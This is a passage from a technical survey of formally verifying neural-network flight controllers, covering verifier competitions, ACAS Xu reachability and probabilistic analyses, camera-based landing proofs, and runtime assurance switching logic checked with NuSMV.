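| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 0 | 16 to 18 | 14.2 |

Three tools solved every query, including P1 for all 45 networks. α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up. nnenum was usually even faster and didn't use a graphics processor, although two queries took it about a minute. SobolBox, by contrast, samples inputs and reports a proof if its estimate of the output range contains no violation, so its "proofs" are unsound.

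For larger networks, size affects the results less than one might expect. The table below shows how many queries α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, solved in 2025.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
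| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 |

α,β-CROWN solved all the queries for VGG16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some VGG16 queries change only a single pixel and the transformer benchmark excludes easy queries. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

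The Relusplitter benchmark more clearly separates how hard a network is to verify from the function it computes. It rewrites existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the benchmark's queries.

α,β-CROWN won the competition again in 2026, ahead of twelve other tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a new benchmark based on six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each, and 14 per cent of queries on the worst network timed out.

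### A collision avoidance network that had already flown

In 2023, engineers used Marabou to check a network that had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which were trained to copy a table, it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a simulator rewards or penalises the controller's actions.

The network steers an aircraft similar to a Cessna 208 Caravan around an intruder and back to its original course. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, and one output, which sets a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. An ACAS Xu network has more than twice as many ReLUs. During training, the simulator penalised the network whenever the two aircraft came within 2,000 metres of each other.

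The engineers had to adapt the problem to Marabou, which accepted only linear conditions on inputs and outputs. The network's output passes through tanh, which Marabou did not support. Because tanh always increases, they could remove it and convert each limit on the turn rate into a limit on the value before tanh. One relation between the inputs contained a sine, so they fixed the angle to the goal in each query, and the results cover only the angles they chose.

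Their main property concerned the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If the two speeds are equal, the distance d changes at a rate proportional to

$$\dot d \;\propto\; \cos(\beta - \psi) - \cos(\beta - \omega\,\Delta t)$$

where β is the direction of the intruder, ψ is its heading relative to the ownship's, and ωΔt is the angle the ownship turns in the next second. When both angles in the formula are between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks exactly if ωΔt is greater than ψ. This turns a trigonometric condition into a linear one that Marabou can check.

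The ownship can turn at most 3 degrees in a second, so its choice of turn matters only if ψ is between −3 and 3 degrees. Within this range, the engineers looked for cases where the network let the distance shrink when a different turn would have prevented this. They sampled intruder directions from 0 to 180 degrees, and Marabou found a violation for each one.

They then checked what the network does in six familiar situations:

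- The two aircraft approach head-on.
- The intruder overtakes from behind.
- It flies alongside in the same direction.
- It passes alongside in the opposite direction.
- It approaches from the right.
- It is far away, so the ownship should not turn sharply.

The network behaved as expected in only one of the six. In a separate test of local robustness at five points, a change of 0.02 in the normalised inputs switched the command at one point from a strong left turn to a right turn. An aircraft that received such commands in succession could swing back and forth.

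The engineers attribute these mistakes to limited training data, because simulated flights rarely reached the 2,000-metre boundary with nearly parallel headings. That rarity also limits what the counterexamples mean. The network does make a mistake at each of these inputs, but Marabou did not show that a flight could reach them, and coming slightly closer than 2,000 metres is not a collision. The engineers suggest adding the counterexamples to the training data or starting simulations from them.

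### Single decisions and written requirements

Each query in the Marabou study was an open-loop property, so it concerned only one decision of the network. But engineers can sometimes choose a condition on single decisions that guarantees safety over time.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues did this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* for a simplified encounter in which two aircraft fly towards each other and can only change altitude. They first worked out, without the network, which states are critical, meaning that a collision is still avoidable but only with the right action now. A network that acts correctly in every critical state avoids all collisions.

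One study divided the state space into 23.2 million small cubes, of which about 185,000 were critical. It used the SMT solver Z3 to check a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Z3 proved only 21,400 cubes safe, and more than 90 per cent of the others contained a counterexample. Some counterexamples may be harmless because the limits on the permitted actions were deliberately cautious. Only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, so ordinary simulation would mostly have missed the problem.

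Many networks have no requirement as precise as this one. Local robustness is popular partly because specifying it takes only an example and a radius. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked it for two Boeing networks with the verifier Venus, which represents each ReLU's state by a variable that is 0 or 1. One network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because of a vehicle on the ground, and Venus answered every query about it in less than a second. For a much larger image classifier with about 100,000 neurons, 12 of 20 queries at a medium radius reached the two-hour limit.

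Kouvaros and colleagues list richer specifications as an open challenge, especially for perception. The taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP places a generative network in front of the controller, so camera images do not have to be defined by a formula. The generative network produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other visual variation, which leaves the verifier with only four inputs. The proof covers the images that network can produce, but a real camera may record others.

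Until recently, the competition's specification language was also too limited to compare the taxiing controller's output directly with a formula in its inputs, so the benchmark used a network with added connections that copied the inputs to the output. A new version, released in 2026, can relate several networks, or several runs of one network, to each other. Ladner and colleagues list two new ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in this version, one of them for monotonicity, meaning that an output always moves in one direction as an input grows.

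### Real numbers and floating-point programs

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the program on board rounds. A network with one ReLU shows how this can invalidate a proof:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

For x = 1, the exact result is 1, but the program returns 0 because the usual 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. A proof that y is positive would therefore hold for the formula but not for the program. Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, so their rounding errors are usually smaller.

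A verifier also rounds its own calculations, so it may compute a slightly positive lower bound when the true bound is slightly negative. PyRAT avoids this by accounting for rounding in its bounds, but its developers claim this only for CPUs, not GPUs.

Small numerical differences affected the scores in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once without tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Without tolerance, NNV won the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs and no recorded errors. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

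A tolerance slightly relaxes the property, so one tool can correctly prove the original version while another correctly refutes the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must therefore satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but do not settle which answer is right.

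Engineers can allow for rounding error by adding a margin to what they prove. If they prove that y is at least 0.01, y remains positive under any rounding error smaller than 0.01. They still need a reliable limit on the error, which depends on the weights, the number format and the order of the additions.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes some of this uncertainty, because additions are exact unless they overflow, and their order doesn't matter. Tools such as QNNVerifier can check the program's code directly, but verifiers for fixed-point networks have handled much smaller examples.

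### Can anyone check the verifier?

A false proof is harder to notice than a false counterexample, which is easy to expose by running the network. When tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the organisers accept a refutation only if its counterexample is valid, so a false proof is not penalised unless a tool finds a valid counterexample. The published counts of wrong answers are therefore minimums.

One benchmark tests verifiers on networks that contain hidden counterexamples. All 50 of its properties in 2025 were false, but NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18 as proved. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50, but its developers had proposed the benchmark. None of these three tools gave a wrong answer on ACAS Xu, and their agreement there is some evidence that the results are right.

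Checking matters even more when an AI has written the verifier. Over two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University had the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026.

A proof certificate lets a user check a result without trusting the tool that produced it. For the altitude network with e between 2 and 4 and r between −4 and 3, a certificate could consist of two lines:

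| Second ReLU | Lower bound on y | Multiples of the input limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | 2e − r | 2 × (e ≥ 2) and 1 × (r ≤ 3) | y ≥ 1 |
| active | e − 2r + 6 | 1 × (e ≥ 2) and 2 × (r ≤ 3) | y ≥ 2 |

A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the inequalities add up as stated. It does not search, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions. If a linear case has no solution, some multiples of its inequalities always add up to a contradiction. But the certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier examined, so it can be very long for a difficult query.

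Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate would expose false proofs like those in the hidden-counterexample benchmark, but it would still apply to a network that uses exact arithmetic unless the verifier also modelled rounding.

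## How is a learned controller verified together with the aircraft it steers?

Each command changes the aircraft's motion, and with it the measurements behind the next command. The small altitude network shows what an open-loop proof can therefore miss. It provably advises a climb whenever the altitude error e is at least 2 and the climb rate r is at most 1. Suppose the error falls by r in each step, while r rises by 1 if the network advises a climb and falls by 1 if it doesn't. A flight that starts at e = 2, r = 0 then goes like this:

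| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude error e | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Climb rate r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Climb advised? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | |

The network satisfies the proved property at every step, yet the aircraft flies past its target altitude and ends up three times as far from it as at the start. The worst decision comes at step 6, when the aircraft is slightly too high and descending quickly, but the network doesn't advise a climb. An engineer could write an open-loop property to forbid that, but only after thinking of the situation. The closed-loop property "e always stays between −4 and 4" exposes the fault even if no one has anticipated that situation.

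### One cycle of reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the set of states the aircraft could be in after each step, much as NuSMV does in its rounds. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every flight from the starting set is safe. A program can't compute the exact sets for a neural network combined with nonlinear equations of motion, so it computes larger sets that are easier to describe and certain to contain the exact ones.

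Clavière, Asselin and colleagues applied this to ACAS Xu in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Their model contains the intruder's position relative to the ownship, its relative heading and both speeds. They represent a set of states as a box, with an interval for each of these quantities, paired with the command in force. One such set contains every state in which the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead and up to 20 feet to one side, flying towards the ownship, and the advisory is "clear of conflict".

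Each cycle lasts one second:

1. The current command determines which of the five networks runs.
2. Interval arithmetic converts the box of positions into ranges for the network's inputs, such as distance and direction.
3. ReluVal, a verifier based on bound propagation, computes a range for each of the five scores. Every advisory that could have the lowest score counts as a possible next command.
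4. The aircraft keep flying under the old command while the controller computes. A solver for the equations of motion, which accounts for its own numerical error, finds a box for all positions during the second and a smaller box for the positions at the end.
5. If the first box comes within 500 feet of the ownship, the proof fails. Otherwise the program pairs the second box with each possible next command, and each pair begins a new cycle.

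Step 4 covers every instant, so the analysis can't miss a collision that happens between two decisions, as the nuXmv model with its six-second steps could. However, one box can lead to five new ones, and after 20 seconds there could be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues therefore allow only five boxes per cycle for each starting box. If there are more, the program merges the two closest boxes with the same command into the smallest box that contains both.

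### How the error grows

Upright boxes are a poor fit for an aircraft that turns. Seen from the ownship, a turn rotates the set of possible intruder positions. A rotated square needs a larger upright box around it, and the next cycle starts from that larger box. If the ownship turns by an angle φ in each cycle, the width w of the box grows by wrapping alone according to

$$w_{k+1} = w_k\,(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)$$

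In a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, the box widens by a factor of 1.051 each second, so after 20 seconds it is 2.7 times as wide as at the start. The true set has only rotated by 60 degrees and would fit into a box 1.37 times as wide. The analysis has to treat the extra space as possible positions for the intruder, even though the intruder can never occupy it.

The network amplifies this error. A larger box of states produces wider ranges for the network's scores, so more advisories look possible. The analysis then follows both a left turn and a right turn from the same box, although the network gives only one advisory in each state. Merging boxes adds more states that the aircraft cannot reach.

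Smaller starting boxes help, as do shorter steps within each second. Another remedy is to use shapes that can rotate. A zonotope, for example, is a sum of line segments that can point in any direction. A Taylor model goes further and describes each quantity as a polynomial p in the starting state plus an interval I for the remaining error. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rule for the error interval of a product:

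$$I = \mathrm{Int}(p_1)\,I_2 + \mathrm{Int}(p_2)\,I_1 + I_1 I_2$$

where Int(p) is the range of the polynomial. If both polynomials range from 1 to 3 and both errors are ±0.1, the error of the product is ±0.61. The polynomial part keeps track of rotation, but the error intervals still grow with each operation, and a long flight involves a great many.

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

Clavière and colleagues start each encounter when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, the assumed range of the ownship's sensors. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder flies straight, and the ownship immediately turns at the commanded rate.

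The researchers divided the 8,000-foot circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. When the analysis failed for a box, the program split it into eight smaller ones, and it could split each of those once more if the analysis failed again. The computation took about 12 days on a 24-core computer and proved that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart for 90.3 per cent of the starting states.

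The other 9.7 per cent are undecided, because the analysis may have failed there only because of its own error. About three quarters of the states with an intruder approaching from the front left or front right were proved safe, compared with 85 to 100 per cent elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the map of proved states in flight, with a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter begins outside it. They considered only intruders whose own heading takes them into the circle, so the map does not include the situation in property P4, where the ownship catches up with a slower aircraft from behind.

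When a forward analysis fails to prove safety, it gives no collision to examine. Backward analysis starts from the collisions and works out which earlier states could have led to them. Bak and Tran (2022) used it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They rounded the aircraft's state before passing it to the network, which divides the states into cells. All the states in a cell produce the same network input, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. Their program starts from the collision states, steps back one decision at a time, and keeps only the earlier states where the network gives the advisory that leads to the later ones.

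The proof failed even though their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. They made the rounding finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed a collision. Sensor noise or an erratic intruder can't explain these collisions. The result is compatible with the partial proof by Clavière and colleagues, because that proof fixed both speeds and left almost a tenth of its starting states undecided. The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the result doesn't show that later versions are unsafe.

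### Meeting in the middle

Forward sets become less accurate towards the end of a flight and backward sets towards its beginning. The FABRIC strategy combines them so that neither has to cover the whole flight. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) divide a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, they check that no forward set touches the region and that the last forward set does not overlap any backward set.

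A proof that the aircraft reaches its goal needs a different kind of backward set from a safety proof. The safety set must contain every state that may lead to the unsafe region, but it can include extra states. The goal set must contain only states that lead to the goal whatever the disturbance, even if it omits some of them. FABRIC computes the two sets in separate runs.

Working backwards through a network is difficult because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so the input can't be recovered from the output. Akinwande and colleagues use an optimisation program to estimate the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the possible predecessor states. The first search covers the aircraft's whole operating range, so the approximations of the network and the aircraft's motion are loose. The resulting bounds form a box, which becomes the new search range, and the program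 repeats the calculation until the box hardly shrinks. On a model of aircraft attitude, this made the computed set of predecessor states about 200 times smaller in volume.

The table compares running times for the largest controllers tested. A single forward-only run proves both safety and arrival at the goal, so the FABRIC column shows the total time for its two runs.

| Model | State variables | Steps | Forward only (s) | FABRIC (s) |
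|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with an actuator (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| Simplified car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

FABRIC helps most with the car. For the aircraft, it takes twice as long as forward analysis to check both properties, but an engineer who only needs to prove safety would save time, because that run takes 4,182 seconds. Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, and only two of the ten steps for the aircraft were backward.

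### The network and the aircraft in one calculation

Many closed-loop tools analyse the network and the aircraft's motion separately and pass boxes, which give a range for each variable, between the two analyses. This loses the connection between a state and the command it produces. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues combine the network and the equations of motion in one graph. For a flight of 50 steps, the graph contains 50 copies of each, linked in sequence. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term in the equations between two linear functions, so a verifier can carry linear bounds through the whole graph as if it were one large network.

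In the default mode, CLIPPER still encloses the states in a box after each step, which is fast but loses the relations between quantities. If the resulting sets are too large to prove the property, it switches to linear formulas in terms of the starting state, which keep those relations across steps. Besides splitting the problem on a ReLU or a starting value, it can split on an intermediate value, such as the aircraft's heading at step 15, which an open-loop verifier cannot do. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting mid-run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

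Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 2025 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, which has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. The times below are in seconds and come from their own runs, not from official competition results. A dash means the tool failed or its sets were too imprecise.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
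|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |

The airplane benchmark's specification is false, so the times for it measure only how long the tools took to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved the specification in six of the eight benchmark problems where it is true. No tool could handle the quadrotor or the spacecraft. The spacecraft has only four state variables, so the number of dimensions is not the only difficulty. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and Navigation, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA uses zonotopes, whereas CLIPPER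 reports axis-aligned boxes and needs more splits to offset the wrapping error.

Before running the tools, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with a step-by-step approximation, using the forward Euler method. A proof for this model doesn't cover the moments between steps or the approximation's error. Clavière and colleagues covered both, but only for two-dimensional motion at constant speed.

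### From cells to probabilities

Reachability analysis considers every possible disturbance, regardless of its likelihood. A system therefore counts as unsafe even if a collision would require a pilot to react wrongly five times in a row. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates the probability of a collision.

*Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) verifies networks loosely based on the vertical version of ACAS X together with the aircraft they steer. Its lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the Reluplex study. The system has nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs and four inputs: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds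 and τ, which here is the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

The method turns this continuous system into a finite one that a model checker can handle:

1. A program divides the input space into cells, and ReluVal determines which advisories the network could give in each.
2. If a cell allows several advisories, the program splits it, down to a minimum size. Cells end up small near the boundaries between advisories and large elsewhere.
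3. For each advisory and each way the aircraft might respond, the program finds all the cells that the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. It assigns a collision probability of 1 to the cells that contain a near midair collision and works backwards from them.

The result is a Markov decision process, the kind of model from which the designers of ACAS Xu computed their original table. In that calculation the choice of action belonged to the designer, who wanted the best one. Here it represents uncertainty about the network, so the program assumes the worst:

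$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C'_i} P(c')$$

A_c contains the advisories possible in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of response i, and C′ᵢ contains the cells it could lead to. Suppose an advisory has three possible responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they lead to have collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.105. If a second advisory in the same cell gives 0.06, the cell gets the larger value, 0.105.

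Taking the worst case twice keeps the method sound, but the error can become too large for the result to be useful. Katz and colleagues measured this on a simpler version in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. Their bounds are for encounters that begin 40 seconds before horizontal separation is lost.

| How the program divides the space | Cells | Time (s) | Bound on collision probability |
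|---|---|---|---|
| small cells only where advisories change | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| also where successor cells' probabilities differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| the same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| also where advisories differ in risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The first bound holds for any system, so it is useless. Analyzing the network's decisions precisely was not enough, because most of the remaining error came from the aircraft's motion.

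For the full model, the calculation took about ten days and gave an upper bound of 0.0605 on the collision probability. This bound is for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending rapidly. For level flight, the bound is 0.0473. The model makes pessimistic assumptions about pilots, who respond to each advisory a second late and accelerate in the wrong direction a fifth of the time. In simulations, the collision probability was lower. The bound depends on the assumed probabilities, so the collision probability could exceed it if an intruder deliberately flew towards the ownship.

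### Landing by camera

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) also divides the state space into cells, but for a controller that takes camera images of the runway as input. Santa Cruz and Shoukry first represent the camera as a ReLU network with hand-calculated weights. This network computes where the edges of the runway appear in the image and sets a pixel to 1 if an edge crosses it. They then connect its output to the controller's input, which gives one network from the aircraft's position to its pitch command.

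A ReLU network computes only piecewise-linear functions, so it cannot exactly represent perspective, in which an object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by describing the aircraft's position in terms of where the ends of the runway would appear in the image. The rest of the camera model is then piecewise linear and needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge. For two edges and an image of only 16 × 16 pixels, that is 34,816 ReLUs, compared with 256 in the controller.

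The proof combines a bounded model checker with a network verifier:

1. The program divides the space into 16³ = 4,096 cells and calculates where the aircraft goes from the centre of each.
2. It assumes that the command anywhere in a cell differs from the command at the centre by at most μ. From μ and the equations of motion, it works out how far apart two flights from the same cell can end up.
3. It adds a transition to every cell within that distance, and the model checker tests whether the resulting finite model can reach an unsafe cell.
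4. It raises μ until the property fails, which gives the largest variation that is still safe.
5. PeregriNN, a network verifier, checks for each cell whether the network really stays within that limit.

Splitting the verification is useful because it spares the model checker the network's arithmetic and the network verifier the analysis of a whole flight. Santa Cruz and Shoukry found a limit of 1.1 and report that the network satisfied it. The model checker took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each value of μ, and the network verifier, PeregriNN, averaged 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days, but the published timings cover only 100 random cells and the first 500.

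The property requires only that the aircraft avoid one unsafe combination of position, altitude and pitch. It does not require a safe touchdown on the runway. The model checker searched 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight. The aircraft flies at a constant speed and always points towards the runway, so the controller commands only the pitch rate.

### What a proof about images assumes

*NNLander-VeriF* models the camera as an ideal pinhole whose image contains only the two runway edges. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model can't include image noise. The proof therefore doesn't cover images altered by a shadow across the runway, worn paint or a raindrop on the lens, even when it covers the aircraft's position.

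Another way is to leave images out of the model altogether. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, consider an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. In place of the camera and the network, they assume only that the estimate equals the true state plus an error e within fixed limits:

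$$\hat{x} = x + e, \qquad e \in \mathcal{E}$$

The analysis then assumes that the error always takes the value most likely to push the aircraft off course. For each starting state, it computes how close the aircraft comes to a failure under the worst sequence of errors. The state is safe if that distance is greater than zero. Because the taxiing control law is simple, the analysis can calculate the worst error exactly. If the control law is a neural network, a network verifier supplies the range of possible commands, and the proof remains sound but becomes more conservative.

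This Hamilton–Jacobi method can find tighter sets than box-based methods, but it usually needs a grid over the whole state space. Such a grid is practical for a taxiing aircraft with three state variables but requires a great deal of computation for a quadrotor with twelve.

As Lin and colleagues point out, the limits on the error can always be set wide enough to cover whatever happens in service, but limits that are too wide may make any proof impossible. Without a model of the images, establishing the limits requires testing the camera and the network on real runways. The table compares the available options, including the generative image model from the VNN-COMP taxiing benchmark.

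| Model of the camera | Assumption the proof relies on |
|---|---|
| Geometric formula | the camera sees only what the formula draws |
| Generative network | every real image resembles one that the network can produce |
| Limits on the estimation error | the error never exceeds the limits, in any weather or light |

The third assumption is the easiest to monitor, because a second position sensor can reveal an excessive error in flight. No equally simple test can show whether a real image is among those that a generative network can produce.

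### Weights that change in flight

These methods all assume fixed weights, but an adaptive controller keeps changing its weights as it learns in flight. A 2010 bounded verification of a neural adaptive flight controller dealt with this case. A reachability analysis would have to treat each changing weight as another state variable, with the learning rule determining how it changes.

Le and colleagues analyse a related problem in which the controller is not a neural network. It plans a few steps ahead and improves the plan by gradient descent, the same kind of calculation that trains a network. They treat each improvement as a step of a second, digital system inside the physical one. For a small two-dimensional quadcopter, the plan adds eight variables to the six that describe the aircraft, and five seconds of flight involve 250 gradient steps. The formula for a single component of the gradient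 has 75 nonlinear terms, while for a pole balanced on a moving cart, the numerator of the formula alone has 31,158 such terms.

Their controller also starts each plan from zero, which stops the digital error from carrying over directly from one plan to the next. An adaptive network has no such reset because it must keep what it has learned. Even 50 changing weights would add 50 dimensions to the analysis, and none of the tools in the ARCH-COMP comparison could verify a twelve-dimensional quadrotor model.

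## Can NuSMV check the hand-written logic around a learned controller?

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can restrict how long it controls the aircraft. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the aircraft while the learned controller flies it, and a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified backup controller when the aircraft nears a limit. The switch and the mode logic around it have finitely many states, so NuSMV can check them regardless of the network's size.

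### Monitor, switch and backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as having a backup controller that computes a safe command all the time and a decision module that selects which controller's command reaches the aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't need the same abilities. A backup might only be able to circle or fly home.

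Airliners have used the same idea without learned controllers. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

The switching rule has to suit the aircraft and controller, so engineers must design a new one for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Each project therefore adds new hand-written logic, which can contain the same kinds of error that NuSMV found in flight guidance systems.

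### A contract in place of the network

NuSMV doesn't have to compute the network. A free variable can represent its output, so that NuSMV explores every command the network could give. If a requirement depends on what the network does, the engineer can narrow the choice with an assume-guarantee contract, which promises something about a component's outputs as long as its inputs meet a stated assumption. For a network N, with assumed inputs A and guaranteed outputs G, the contract is

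$$x \in A \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in G$$

A network verifier can prove this property because it is open-loop. NuSMV then checks the surrounding logic with a component that may output anything in G in place of the network. The real network is one such component as long as its inputs stay in A, so under that condition NuSMV's proof also holds for the real network.

The argument is valid for every LTL requirement, because an LTL requirement must hold on all runs. It can fail for a CTL formula that uses the quantifier E ("on some run"), because the formula might be true only because of an output that the real network never gives.

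*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) also uses contracts to derive the switching rule for one component at a time. Earlier methods had to combine all the components into one model first, and the number of states could grow exponentially.

### A small model of the switch

In this example, the learned controller can command a left turn, a right turn or straight flight, and the backup always circles left. The learned controller's contract is that it never reverses a turn in a single step.

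```
MODULE main
VAR
  alarm   : boolean;                  -- the monitor's flag
  network : {left, straight, right};  -- learned controller
  mode    : {learned, backup};        -- controller in command
DEFINE
  command := case
    mode = learned : network;
    TRUE           : left;
  esac;
ASSIGN
  init(mode) := learned;
  next(mode) := case
    alarm : backup;
    TRUE  : learned;
  esac;
TRANS network = left  -> next(network) != right
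TRANS network = right -> next(network) != left
LTLSPEC G (alarm -> X (mode = backup))
LTLSPEC G (mode = backup -> F (mode = learned))
LTLSPEC G (command = right -> X (command != left))
```

The two `TRANS` lines are the contract. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory selects the network, so a verifier could check a contract like this separately for each network.

The first requirement, a safety property, is that the backup is in command at the next step after an alarm. It holds for every possible sequence of alarms and network outputs.

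The second is the liveness property that the learned controller eventually gets control back. It is false, because the alarm may stay on forever. The line `FAIRNESS !alarm` restricts the check to runs in which the alarm is off infinitely often, and the property then holds. But this is an assumption about the aircraft and its sensors, and it fails if the backup never brings the aircraft back within its limits or if a broken sensor keeps the alarm on.

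The third requirement extends the network's contract to the whole system, so that the aircraft never goes from a right turn to a left turn in one step. NuSMV finds a counterexample with or without the fairness line:

| Step | Alarm | Network's output | In command | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | right | learned controller | right |
| 1 | off | straight | backup | left |

The network satisfies its contract and the backup never changes its command, so the fault lies in the handover. The opposite reversal can occur when the learned controller takes over again. Commanding straight flight for one step after every change of controller prevents both reversals, but it delays the backup's turn by one step.

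### What the model cannot show

NuSMV proves the first requirement even for a monitor that never raises the alarm, because the model doesn't connect the alarm to the aircraft's position. Other methods have to show that the alarm comes early enough and that the backup can then recover the aircraft.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used the theorem prover PVS for this and treated the learned controller as a black box. Their rule divides the proof into three parts:

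1. At the start, the aircraft is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup could take over safely.
2. While the learned controller flies between two checks, the aircraft stays safe. If the monitor's condition has failed by the next check, the backup can still take over safely.
3. From any state in which it may have to take over, the backup keeps the aircraft safe.

One of their examples is an aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller may fly in an inner circle. In the ring around it, the backup turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies straight back. If the monitor checks the position at least every τ seconds, a sufficient width for the ring is

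$$\tau\sqrt{V_x^2 + V_y^2} + 2R$$

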